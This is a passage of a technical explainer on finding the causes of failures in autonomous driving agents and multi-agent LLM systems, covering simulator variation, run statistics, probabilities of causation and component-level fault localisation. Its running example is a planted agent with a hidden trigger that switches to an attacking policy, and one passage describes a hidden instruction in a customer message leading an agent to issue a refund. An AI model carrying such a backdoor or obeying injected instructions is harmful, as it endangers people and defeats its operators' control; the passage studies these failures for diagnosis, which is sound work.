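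Such judgments can be unreliable. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the complete rules of small simulated systems. DeepSeek R1 got 96% of steps right when running a system forward, but only 32% when identifying which earlier inputs an output had needed. The models usually listed inputs that made no difference. These models are older than today's best, so the gap may now be smaller.

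Ma and colleagues' method builds a causal graph from the log and estimates how much the outcome would have improved if each agent or step had worked normally. They tested it on two benchmarks, including Who&When, a collection of 184 failures in which people had marked the responsible agent and step. The method found the right step in up to 36.2% of cases, compared with fewer than one in five for earlier methods, but it still picked the wrong step most of the time. Changes based on its findings raised task success by an average of 22.4%.

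Ma and colleagues also give a doubtful reason for reversing the arrows that show how data passed between agents. They reverse them to point from cause to effect, but in their own example, bad data from an earlier agent makes a later one fail, so the influence already runs in the same direction as the data.

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) reruns the agent instead. In one example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund is the harmful action, but the agent made the mistake one step earlier, when it decided to refund the order.

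Shah's method has the same model redo a step's decision, then continues the run many times to see how often the failure returns. This makes harmless early steps look like causes. If the agent decides to issue the refund 30% of the time, rerunning from the order lookup avoids the refund in 70% of runs because the agent also remakes the later refund decision. Shah therefore picks the *latest* step where redoing the decision still makes a measurable difference. This is like searching for the cutoff at 4 seconds in the Highway run. In a small artificial test with a known answer, the method found the right step.

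The two rules can give different answers for the same failure. If one agent writes a bad query and another could have noticed it but didn't, correcting either step might save the task. The query is then the earliest decisive error, while Shah's rule would probably identify the missed check. A developer may want to fix both.

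## Random variation, number of runs and simulator errors

Shah's method reruns each step many times because a language model may decide differently on each attempt. Driving simulations vary too, so a single changed run that ends safely is weak evidence that the change mattered. In the planted agent's attacks, the other car gets away about one time in ten, so an experimenter who changed something irrelevant and ran the simulation once might see a safe ending by chance and conclude that the change had worked.

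Rare failures are more misleading. Suppose policy A misjudges a certain gap in 5% of runs, and an analyst picks one of the runs that crashed. If the analyst reruns it with an irrelevant change, that change will appear to prevent the crash 95% of the time.

### Repeating the unchanged run

The first step is to repeat the failing run unchanged, perhaps 20 times, and count the failures. If it fails 18 times, a run with an irrelevant change would still be safe about 10% of the time, and two such runs in a row would both be safe about 1% of the time. If it fails only once, the original crash was largely bad luck, and the experimenter needs many more runs or a more consistent outcome to measure, such as the start of an attack.

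Simplifying the scene can also reduce random variation. Valle and colleagues found that shortened failing tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, and they explain that the removed parts had been adding variation of their own.

### Inconsistent repeats in driving simulators

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran each randomly generated test ten times without changing anything. They used 1,000 tests for each combination of simulator and driving program, except for the slow driving program Transfuser, for which they used 100. BeamNG is a simulator with detailed vehicle physics. The table shows how many tests passed in some runs and failed in others, for the requirement with the most such tests.

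| Simulator and driving program | Requirement | Inconsistent tests |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in controller | distance from pavements and fixed objects | 16% |
| CARLA, Pylot | distance from other vehicles | 6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | staying in lane | 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in controller | distance from other vehicles | 74% |
| BeamNG, built-in controller on empty one-lane roads | staying in lane | 1% |

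One odd run in ten makes a test inconsistent, so a figure of 74% does not mean that a second run reverses the result 74% of the time. Still, a single run can miss many failures. In BeamNG, running each random test once revealed 240 lane-keeping failures, while running each one ten times revealed 669.

Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 inconsistent tests in CARLA. Only one broke the laws of physics, when the streets disappeared from under the car. In eight, the car suddenly began to spin, and in nine it hit other vehicles in some runs but not in others. They recommend discarding only the physically impossible case, because the others may reveal real faults in the driving program. An earlier study, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), found that 1% to 5% of its tests were inconsistent and left them all out of its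 data. An analyst looking for triggers who did the same would lose failures that depend on close timing between vehicles.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin also ran each scenario ten times. They counted a scenario as inconsistent if the number of violations of any requirement changed between runs. This happened in 96 of 220 scenarios in CARLA (43.6%) and 3 of 1,000 in MetaDrive. The driving programs and scenarios also differed between the two simulators, so the gap may not be entirely due to the simulators themselves.

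In repeated runs of one CARLA scenario, a car in the next lane sometimes pulled ahead of the tested car and cut in, causing a severe collision. In other runs it cut in while still behind, and the tested car recovered from a lighter impact. An experimenter who had changed something between two such runs could easily have mistaken that change for the cause of the different outcome.

All 220 CARLA scenarios differed in some detail between repeats, and 217 did so within the first three observations. Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that most of the variation began while CARLA was setting up the scene. They recommend checking a simulator before the main experiment by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each.

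### Matched seeds

A random seed is a number from which a program generates its sequence of random numbers. Giving two runs the same seed lets the experimenter compare them with the same random numbers. Zhang and colleagues had to infer the state of the world from video, but a simulator can reproduce the random events from a recorded seed.

However, two runs with the same seed can end up using different random numbers for the same decisions. Suppose a traffic program goes through the cars in a fixed order and draws a random number for each one to determine whether it changes lanes. If the experimenter deletes the third car, the fourth car gets the number that the third would have used, and every later draw shifts too. Later draws also shift if a car behaves differently after the change and needs an extra draw.

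One solution is to give each car its own sequence of random numbers and reserve a particular number for each moment. The same number can still have a different effect, for instance if it would make a car change lanes but the next lane is now occupied. The experimenter's change caused that difference, so it belongs in the comparison.

A seed also controls only the randomness the software generates from it. Osikowicz and colleagues list other likely sources of variation, including the order in which parallel tasks finish, rounding errors, and code that uses real time instead of simulated time. Running the same seed twice without changing anything shows whether these sources matter.

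### Counting pairs that disagree

Suppose an experimenter suspects that a car close behind makes policy A more likely to crash. They run 100 matched pairs, with the car present in one run of each pair and absent in the other. Policy A crashes in 12 of the runs with the car and 4 of the runs without it.

| | Crash without the car | No crash without the car |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with the car | 3 | 9 |
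| No crash with the car | 1 | 87 |

In 90 pairs, both runs ended the same way, so only the other ten help to show which version is more dangerous. Nine of them crashed only with the car behind. If the car made no difference, each of the ten would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to one would be

2 × (10 + 1)/2¹⁰ = 22/1,024 ≈ 2%.

This is McNemar's test. Treating the 200 runs as unrelated and comparing 12 crashes with 4 gives a p-value of about 6.5%, which is weaker evidence from the same simulations. Pairing helps because both runs in a pair meet much the same traffic. If the seeds lose alignment early, the advantage mostly disappears, but the test remains valid.

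### How many runs are enough

Zero failures in *n* runs does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 15% after 20 safe runs and about 2% after 150. This approximation is poor for very small numbers of runs. The exact bound after a single safe run is 95%, so one safe run is compatible with almost any failure rate between 0% and 95%.

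The bound applies only to the situations the experimenter sampled. If all 150 runs started from the same scene, they show that crashes are rare in that scene, but other traffic may be more dangerous.

Comparing two failure rates can take very few runs or a great many. To tell 90% from 2%, five runs of each version are enough to give an 88% chance of a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, using Fisher's exact test. Telling 4% from 2% takes about 1,140 runs of each version for an 80% chance. The usual approximation for the number of runs per version is

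*n* ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²,

where 7.85 comes from the 5% level and the 80% chance. The approximation does not work for samples as small as five. Because the difference between the rates is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of runs. Amini and colleagues needed an average of 5.6 minutes for each run with Pylot, so at that speed 2,280 runs would take almost nine days.

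### Testing many conditions

Testing at the 5% level means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm for each condition that has no effect. If an analyst tests 20 such conditions, the expected number of false triggers is 20 × 0.05 = 1. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Trying several thresholds for "above" or several definitions of dense traffic adds to the number of tests, even if the analyst reports only the best one.

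To guard against false triggers, the analyst can write down which conditions passed the first round, then test only those on fresh runs with new seeds. A condition with no effect has a 5% chance of passing each round, so among 20 such conditions, the expected number that pass both is 20 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.05. Testing the original runs again would not help, because they would still contain the same coincidence. Fresh runs also give a fairer estimate of the effect's size, since the conditions that pass the first round tend to be those whose effects looked larger than they are. If new runs are too expensive, the analyst can divide the 5% by the number of tests and require a p-value below 0.25% for each of the 20 conditions, but this makes small real effects harder to find.

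### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Once the failure rates are reliable, they can help answer questions about individual runs. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) uses three quantities that Pearl had defined. Let *x* mean that the condition is present and *y* that the run fails, and let *x′* and *y′* mean their opposites. A subscript shows what an experimenter sets, so *y* with the subscript *x′* means that the run would fail if someone removed the condition.

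- The *probability of necessity*, PN = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y), applies to runs where the condition was present and the run failed. It is the probability that such a run would have been safe without the condition.
- The *probability of sufficiency*, PS = P(yₓ | x′, y′), applies to safe runs without the condition. It is the probability that adding the condition would have made such a run fail.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, PNS = P(yₓ, y′ₓ′), applies to all runs. It is the probability that a run would fail with the condition and be safe without it.

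These usually cannot be calculated from failure rates alone, because nobody sees the same run both with and without the condition. Two assumptions make the calculation possible. *Exogeneity* means that the condition occurs independently of whatever else would make a run fail, which holds if the experimenter sets the condition at random. *Monotonicity* means that the condition never prevents a failure.

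For a failure rate of 0.90 with "lane 2 and above" and 0.02 without it, the results are

PN = (0.90 − 0.02)/0.90 = 0.978

PS = (0.90 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02) = 0.898

PNS = 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88.

Of 100 runs with the trigger, 90 crash, and 2 of those would have crashed anyway. The trigger was therefore necessary for 88 of the 90 crashes. Without the trigger, 98 of the 100 runs would have been safe, and adding it would have made 88 of those crash.

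A condition can have a high probability of necessity (PN) and still be only part of the trigger. In the two-by-two experiment, half the runs in lane 2 had a car below the agent, so the failure rate was 46% in lane 2 and 2% elsewhere. "Lane 2" by itself has a PN of 0.96 but a probability of sufficiency (PS) of only 0.45, because moving the agent into lane 2 has no effect when no car is below it.

### When the assumptions fail

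Monotonicity may not quite hold for the planted agent, because the trigger could prevent a crash. Policy A could be about to misjudge a gap when the trigger hands control to policy B, which turns towards a different car that gets away. Tian and Pearl show that, without monotonicity, the formulas give only lower bounds. PN is then between 0.978 and 1, PS between 0.898 and 0.918, and PNS between 0.88 and 0.90.

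These ranges are narrow because the two rates are far apart. With rates of 4% and 2%, PN could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a doubled risk before assigning legal responsibility. That standard is cautious because, without confounding, more than doubling the risk guarantees a PN above 0.5.

Matched seeds can give PN more directly if they stay aligned. In the earlier example with a car close behind, 12 runs crashed with the car present and 9 of those were safe without it, so PN is 9/12 = 0.75. The formula gives (0.12 − 0.04)/0.12 = 0.67. The difference comes from the one pair of runs in which the car behind prevented a crash.

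Confounding causes a larger error. In the first example about "behind another car", the recorded crash rates were 50% with the condition and 20% without it, but traffic density produced the whole difference. Setting the condition either way gave a rate of 35%. The formula for random assignment would give a PN of 0.60. Tian and Pearl's correction, which still assumes monotonicity, adds a second term:

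PN = (0.50 − 0.20)/0.50 + (0.20 − 0.35)/0.25 = 0.60 − 0.60 = 0.

The 0.25 is the share of all runs in which the car was behind another and crashed. The 0.35 has to come from an experiment or from a justified adjustment for traffic density. Given only the recorded rates, PN could be anything from 0 to 1. Combining recordings with experiments gives useful limits even without either assumption, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops ways to narrow those limits when part of the causal graph is known.

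### Failures that appear in only one simulator

A failure that recurs in every repeat can still be caused by the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) gives an example in which the same lane-keeping program drove a 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. The program stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

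The MultiSim method searches for roads on which a program fails in two simulators at once. It then runs each selected road five times in the third simulator and counts the failure as valid only if the program fails every time. When the search used a single simulator, the program had to fail in every rerun in both of the others.

Across three lane-keeping programs, an average of 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for an earlier method that searched in two simulators separately and combined the results, and 47% for a single simulator. MultiSim had an advantage because its failures had already occurred in two simulators before the final check. The 47% is the most useful figure for someone investigating a crash, because it shows that more than half of the failures found in one simulator were not confirmed in the other two.

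Agreement between two simulators also did not reliably predict the result in the third. When a failure appeared in both BeamNG and Donkey, it appeared in Udacity 99% of the time for one driving program but only 25% of the time for another.

Requiring all five reruns to fail is strict. A real failure that occurs in 90% of runs would meet this requirement only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, or 35% if it had to do so in two simulators. The method may therefore reject some real failures. For an agent like the planted one, comparing failure rates between simulators would be better.

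### Low- and high-fidelity simulation

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with different levels of detail. In its tests of the driving program Autoware Mini, the high-fidelity simulator modelled lidar and vehicle physics, while the low-fidelity one gave the program the true positions of objects and used a simpler model of the car's motion. It also tested FrenetiX, a program that plans a car's path, with another pair of simulators.

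Across 592 scenarios, each pair of simulators usually agreed on whether the program failed. SimFusion reports agreement of 78.5% for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, although its precision and recall figures imply that the two numbers are swapped. The simulators agreed mostly on safe runs. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, which is about 4% to 7% of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator.

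The overall agreement rates are also close to what chance would produce. The published precision and recall imply that two unrelated sets of results with the same failure rates would agree about 67% of the time for Autoware Mini and 77% for FrenetiX. Agreement may be this close to chance partly because some scenarios came from an automated search for failures, which can favour scenarios that fail in only one simulator. Even so, when most runs are safe, a high agreement rate is weak evidence that the simulators agree on failures.

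SimFusion trains a classifier to predict when a fast simulator and a detailed one will agree. It uses the fast one in those cases and the detailed one otherwise. On average, it found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the detailed simulator as a search using only that simulator did, with 31% fewer detailed runs. But a pass in the fast simulator is weak evidence of safety. When a sample of tests that had passed there was rerun in the detailed simulator, 20% of the emergency-braking tests and 16% of the FrenetiX tests failed.

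A failure that occurs only in high-fidelity simulation may still be a real weakness of the driving program. If the program brakes too late because it detects a pedestrian poorly, the failure will disappear when a simpler simulator supplies the pedestrian's exact position. But the simpler simulator also changes how the car moves, so comparing the two simulators does not show whether sensing or movement caused the failure.

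### What agreement says about real roads

A failure that recurs in several simulators is unlikely to be caused by a bug or quirk in just one of them, but simulators can share the same mistake. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat vehicles as rigid bodies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between simulators with less in common. The MultiSim study also used all three simulators with the same asphalt, green grass and sunny weather. A failure that occurs in all three might not occur on a real road with worn markings and shadows, and a program that passes might still fail in rain.

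MultiSim assumes that a failure in all three simulators indicates a true defect in the driving program, but did not test this on real roads. SimFusion treats high-fidelity simulation as the correct answer, also without testing this on real roads. Establishing how often a failure occurs on real roads requires measurements from real vehicles, at least to check that the simulated sensors, vehicle movements and other drivers are accurate in the situation that triggers the failure.

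## From the triggering condition to the defect in the agent

A developer who knows the trigger knows when the agent goes wrong, but not what to change. For the planted agent, the trigger is "lane 2 and above" and the defect is the switch to policy B. Keeping the agent out of lane 2 would leave the switch in place. Once the developer finds the switch, they can remove it, but they still need the trigger to recreate the failure and check that the repair works.

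*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example from Apollo. A car had room to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle but stayed behind it. The trigger was the slow vehicle close ahead. The defect was in a filter on the paths that nearby vehicles might take. The filter should have discarded only lane changes, but it also discarded the correct path, so the car expected the other vehicle to get in its way. The repair added one condition to the filter, in a component with more than 29,000 lines of code.

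Driving software like Apollo divides the work among several components. *Localisation* works out the car's own position. *Perception* uses cameras and lidar to detect surrounding objects, and *prediction* estimates where those objects will go. *Planning* chooses a path and speed, and *control* turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The components send one another messages, usually at least ten times a second, so a mistake in an early component can make later ones look defective.

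*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The perception system detected her 5.2 seconds before the collision but kept changing its classification of her. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the car predicted her path incorrectly. The log shows the wrong prediction, but not whether prediction would have worked with a steady classification.

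### Replacing one component at a time

To answer such questions, Wan and colleagues replace components with idealised substitutes and rerun the scene. The simulator has the exact position of every object, so it can supply perfect perception and localisation. It can also supply perfect predictions, because the other road users follow a script and don't react to the car. For control, the simulator moves the car exactly along its planned path. Planning has no substitute, because nobody has a planner that always finds the best path in time.

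The test has four steps:

1. Rerun the failing scene unchanged and check that the violation returns.
2. Replace every component except planning.
3. If the violation remains, look for the defect in planning.
4. If it disappears, restore the original components and replace them one at a time. If replacing one component prevents the violation, look for the defect there.

Suppose a developer builds the planted switch into the planning component of a complete driving system. In the overtaking run, the car hits the blue car two seconds after entering lane 2. In the rerun, planning receives the blue car's exact position and future path, and the car follows every plan perfectly. It still steers at the blue car, so the crash didn't require bad camera data, a wrong prediction or poor steering. Planning produces ten plans a second, so it produced about 20 between the lane change and the collision. The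 developer looks for the first one that leads into the blue car and finds that policy B produced it.

For the other components, Wan and colleagues look for the last message that could have prevented the violation if it had been correct, because an early mistake may be harmless. Perception, for example, often misses distant objects and detects them later. A binary search finds the latest point at which switching to the substitute still prevents the violation. Reruns never produce exactly the same messages, so the method matches messages sent when the car had nearly the same position, speed and acceleration.

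The tool identified the right component and message for all eight real bugs in its test, in at most 17.2 minutes each. However, seven of those bugs were in planning, so a tool that always chose planning would have been right about the component for those seven. With injected errors, the real tool always identified the right component, and the right message in every case except one of the control errors.

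Wan and colleagues also report that the tool reduced the number of messages to inspect by at least 98.5% for the real bugs. This is less informative than it sounds, because they calculate the reduction as 1 − 1/(number of messages), so any tool that correctly picked one message out of 67 would score 98.5%. There is better evidence of the tool's usefulness in a case where they compared the code that ran during a bad plan with the code that ran during a normal one. This narrowed about 400,000 lines down to 53, including the defect, a fixed safety margin that made the car stop for two objects entirely outside its lane.

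ROCAS, another tool from 2024, changes both the scene and the software. According to *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, ROCAS first removes road users that had no influence on the accident. It then reruns the scene with changes to the software's internal state and settings, looking for the setting responsible. This connects a trigger to a defect. The mapping study found only 15 papers on debugging driving systems from January 2015 to February 2025. Two of them reduced a scene to the road users that mattered, and only ROCAS also looked for the defect inside the software.

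### Several defects at once

Wan and colleagues assume that only one component is responsible. They argue that if a bug causes trouble less than once in 18,000 miles, two independent bugs will almost never do so together. But one unusual object can expose several bugs at once, so they need not occur independently. The table shows what component replacement would find in three cars, all with sound planning.

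| Components replaced | Perception defect only | Perception and control defects, either enough | Perception and control defects, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | crash | crash | crash |
| Perception | safe | crash | safe |
| Control | crash | crash | safe |
| All except planning | safe | safe | safe |

If either defect alone is enough to cause the crash, no single replacement prevents it, and step 4 identifies no faulty component. If the crash requires both defects, the tool replaces perception first, gets a safe run and stops. Repairing perception would prevent this crash, but the control defect would remain and could contribute to a different one. Testing pairs of components as well as single ones would avoid both mistakes.

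Interacting defects are common in perception, where several modules process data from different sensors before the system combines their results. In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (2025), Wang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced real perception failures in Autoware, an open-source driving system, and grouped them into seven types. Six of these types involved errors in more than one module.

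In one failure, the car didn't recognise a cyclist next to another vehicle. A neural network that processed lidar data missed the cyclist, and a separate module that grouped lidar points merged the cyclist with the vehicle. Correcting either module could have solved the problem, because the system needed only one good detection. In another failure, the lidar network missed a traffic cone, and a later module on the same branch mistakenly filtered cones out. Correcting the network alone would not have helped that branch, because the filter would still have removed the cone.

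The method replaces module outputs with the correct objects and reruns perception. Where two branches meet, it corrects one and checks whether the combined result improves to determine which branch to investigate. It then splits that branch in half and tests each half, continuing even after it finds one defective module.

With several injected errors, this method found 90% of the responsible modules on average, while Wang and colleagues' version of the 2024 tool found 43%. With a single error, the 2024 tool found 91%. For real failures, the new method's average F1 score was 95%, but this score compared each answer only with the most similar correct explanation. When the scoring required all the correct explanations together, the score for the system that combined cameras and lidar fell from 97% to 78%.

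Wang and colleagues write that they found no failures that required several errors to occur together. The cyclist case seems to be a counterexample, since the system missed the cyclist only because both branches failed.

### Substitutes that hide a defect

Replacing one component with a perfect substitute can hide a defect in another. In the fatal collision, perfect perception would have given the pedestrian a steady classification, and the car would probably have kept track of her movement. A tester would then attribute the failure to perception. But erasing an object's history whenever its classification changes is also a defect, and it would remain even if perception improved. A tester could expose it by supplying the pedestrian's correct position while changing her classification.

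Perfect control can hide a planning defect too. If planning chooses a bend too sharp for the tyres, a real car will skid, but the simulator's substitute for control will follow the path exactly. The violation disappears in step 2, so the test wrongly rules out planning and later attributes the failure to control. Checking whether the car could physically follow each plan would catch this.

A component can also bypass the substitute by reading other data. Wang and colleagues found that Autoware sometimes stopped in front of an uphill ramp as if it were an obstacle. Correcting the list of detected objects made no difference, because planning also read the unfiltered lidar data, which included the ramp. The defect was in planning, specifically in which data it read rather than how it chose a path.

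### Diagnosing a failure from its recording

Component replacement requires a scene that someone can rerun. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) works from accident recordings instead. It first discards stretches of driving that had little to do with the accident. In tests on 110 simulated accidents, this removed 62% of the frames and kept 94% of the important ones.

The tool then uses the rest of the recording to see where other vehicles actually went, and checks possible explanations in order:

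1. Did the car wrongly mark the other vehicle as one to ignore?
2. Did the planned path look safe only because the car had predicted the other vehicle's movement incorrectly?
3. Did the car make a bad decision, such as overtaking at a junction?
4. Was its planned speed unsafe?
5. Did the car fail to follow a safe plan, for example because it skidded?

ACAV found at least one such event in 103 of the 110 accidents. "Out of control" appeared in all 103, because every accident happened in rain or snow. Without safe runs in the same weather for comparison, this is weak evidence that skidding caused any particular crash.

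In 1,206 further accidents with injected errors, ACAV correctly identified the cause in 96% of cases with prediction errors and 86% with planning errors. It usually missed a cause when several related events occurred together. For this test, Sun and colleagues treated an event as the main cause if it lasted much longer than the others. That rule would work badly for an agent whose dangerous driving can continue long after the trigger has ended.

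HINT, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in July 2026, also works from a recording but continues down to the code. It lines up the components' messages in time, finds when the violation occurred, and uses a language model to describe the scene. The model then proposes which component was responsible and tests the most promising hypothesis with scripted checks of the recording. These checks cover three questions:

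- Does the component's output make sense given its inputs?
- Is it consistent with what later components did?
- Does it fit the map and the surrounding objects?

In the overtaking example, the prediction that a nearly stationary vehicle would get in the way doesn't fit the perception output, but the planning decision to stay behind makes sense given that prediction. The model uses such evidence to classify an abnormal output as the original error, a result of an earlier error, a reaction to one, or unrelated. It then rejects or refines the hypothesis and continues.

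To find the code, HINT lists the tasks that the component performed in that scene. For each task, one language-model agent reads only the design documents to work out what the code should do, while another reads only the code to work out what it does. HINT turns the largest mismatch into a suspicion score:

*S* = *p*₀ + (*V* − *p*₀) × *R*_g × *R*_c,

where *V* is the size of the mismatch from 0 to 1, *p*₀ is 1 divided by the number of tasks, *R*_g is the reliability of the design evidence and *R*_c is the completeness of the code analysis. With ten tasks, a mismatch of 0.9 and both *R* values at 0.9, the score is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.81 ≈ 0.75. If the documents are poor and *R*_g is only 0.2, the score falls to 0.24. HINT discards tasks below 0.3, so it can miss a serious defect in badly documented code.

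Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 63 injected defects and nine real bugs in Apollo's prediction, planning and control components. They included a defect only if the car passed the scene without it and failed with it, so each one passed a but-for test. HINT identified the right component for eight of the nine real bugs. The table shows how often it then found the right function or class (a unit of code that groups related functions).

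| Test | Right class ranked first | Right class in top five | Right function in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs, component given | 55.6% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Real bugs, HINT finds component | 44.4% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Injected defects, component given | 46.0% | 74.6% | 90.5% |
| Injected defects, HINT finds component | 42.9% | 66.7% | 81.0% |

Claude Code, a general coding agent, received the failure report, documents and code but not HINT's procedure. It put the right function in its top ten for 56% of the real bugs and 25% of the injected defects. The improvement on injected defects is good evidence that the procedure helps, but on real bugs the difference was only two cases. In another of Zheng and colleagues' tests, the right class ranked first for 22% of real bugs instead of 44%, also a difference of two cases. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better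 with or without the procedure.

In every case, the failure came within five seconds of the faulty behaviour. The planted agent's delayed crash would fall just outside this limit, because policy B took control 5.5 seconds before the collision. HINT also assumes that one component is mainly responsible. It never reruns the scene, so a developer should confirm its answer by replacing that component, if a substitute exists, or repairing the suspected code, and then rerunning the scene.

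The mapping study, published in January 2026, concluded that no automated tool could pinpoint the lines of code behind a driving failure. HINT comes closer but ranks functions, not lines. The lines are hard to find partly because most components run in every scene, so comparing the code used in passing and failing runs reveals little until someone has isolated a single bad output. A defect may also span many lines. An earlier study cited in the mapping study found that repairs changed 104 lines on average.

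Finding the right code is also easier than explaining the failure. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several language-model agents that investigated 12 incidents with driverless mining trucks. Only one agent saw the cause suggested by the person who reported the incident, so that a wrong guess wouldn't mislead the others. The system's top three hypotheses included the right file in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent. But of two experts, one accepted an explanation from the top three in 9 cases and the other in only 4.

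### Policies without separate components

Some agents learn to turn observations directly into actions, so there is no perception or planning component to replace. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, change the agent's training history instead. Their agent drives in CARLA and keeps a table with a value for each action in each situation. After every action during training, it updates the value:

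new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best next value − old value),

where α controls how much the value changes and γ how much future rewards count.

The researchers recorded every update, including "bad experiences" such as collisions, leaving the road or getting too close to an object. They then replayed the updates in the same order from the same starting table. One version skipped the bad experiences. Another neutralised them, keeping the events but removing their penalties. On the full driving task, the original agent reached its destination from 33 of 40 starting positions, and neither altered version reached it from any of them.

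The method can also explain a single decision. At one point, the original agent steered left and braked instead of driving straight ahead and accelerating. In training episode 435, driving straight from a similar position had taken it off the road.

| Training replay | Value of left and brake minus value of straight and accelerate |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.14 |
| Penalty removed from that experience | 0.48 |
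| Experience skipped | −1.49 |

Without that one experience, the agent would have driven straight. With only the penalty removed, it would have slightly preferred steering left. The penalty therefore accounted for 5.66 of the 7.63-point difference, and the rest of the experience for 1.97.

Irfan and colleagues examined 47 decisions made shortly before an altered version of an agent failed. In 46 of them, skipping or neutralising a small group of bad experiences made the original agent choose the failing action. One experience was enough in 25 cases. This suggests that when an agent fails under a known trigger, a developer can look for the defect in its learned policy by checking whether its training lacked bad experiences in that situation or gave them too small a penalty.

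The evidence is weaker for the agent's overall performance than for single decisions. Bad experiences made up 22% of the updates in the last part of training, and the researchers didn't test what happened if they removed the same number of ordinary updates. Replaying a fixed history also differs from retraining, because a different agent would have explored different situations. The exact calculation works only for a table of values, so a neural network would need an approximation. The method also wouldn't find the planted agent's switch, because the agent never learned it.

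### Crashes that no policy could have avoided

The component test can wrongly attribute a crash to planning, because it does so whenever the crash still happens with every other component replaced, and some crashes would happen even with perfect planning. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the car will still be moving at about 12.6 metres per second when it reaches them. From the moment the pedestrian steps out, no policy could prevent the collision unless the car can steer around them.

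A tester can check whether the crash was avoidable by restoring the scene and trying many combinations of steering and braking. One safe run proves that it was. Failing to find a safe run is weaker evidence that the crash was unavoidable, unless the search or a calculation covers everything the car could physically do.

The answer also depends on when the search begins. In one accident that Sun and colleagues describe, by the time the car correctly predicted another vehicle's path, it was less than 14 metres away and travelling at 39 kilometres per hour. Stopping in 14 metres would have required braking at about 4.2 metres per second squared, which is possible on a dry road but difficult on snow. The crash may have been unavoidable by then, but the car had already made a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre at a junction after failing to predict that vehicle's path. Starting the search before the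 manoeuvre could show that a better decision would have prevented the crash.

Irfan and colleagues found a similar problem when they let the original agent take over from an altered version shortly before a failure. It reached the destination in three of nine runs. In the other six, it took over only 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the car left the road, too late to recover. A different policy might have recovered in those six runs, but they show why a good decision at the last moment may not be enough to identify the defect. The tester should repeat the takeover at earlier points until the agent can recover, then look for the mistake between the last successful takeover and the first unsuccessful one.

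## Checking that an explanation is right

Someone who finds the planted switch can confirm the explanation by reading the code. Developers can rarely do this for a fault inside a neural network, so they have to rely on other checks. The table lists five, roughly from weakest to strongest, and gives an example of a wrong explanation that could pass each.

| Check | Wrong explanation that could pass |
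|---|---|
| It sounds plausible | "Dense traffic makes the agent attack" |
| It fits the runs it came from | "Above alone", which fitted both of A3's clips |
| It predicts new runs, both failing and safe | "Lane 2 and above, with a fast car behind", if policy A never enters lane 2 beside another car without one |
| Acting on it prevents the failure | "Above alone", because an agent that is never above another car never attacks |
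| The same method recovers a trigger planted in advance | Any wrong explanation of a failure that is harder to explain than the planted one |

An explanation can pass a strong check and fail a weaker one. The explanation "above alone" passes the fourth check but fails the third, because the agent drives normally when it is above another car in lane 3.

### What sounds plausible

A plausible explanation can still be wrong. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* tested 12 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on driving scenes. The models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or hints in the text, especially when the images were degraded or missing. These answers can't explain what happened in a scene because they don't depend on the image.

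People's sense of a good explanation is also selective. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, describes a story about a fatal car accident that contains more than 20 events and 30 causes in a few paragraphs. People mention only a few of them, and they tend to choose causes that are recent, unusual or intentional. In the delayed crash, where the trigger came 5.5 seconds before the collision, someone who prefers recent causes would choose the short gap to the grey car over the trigger.

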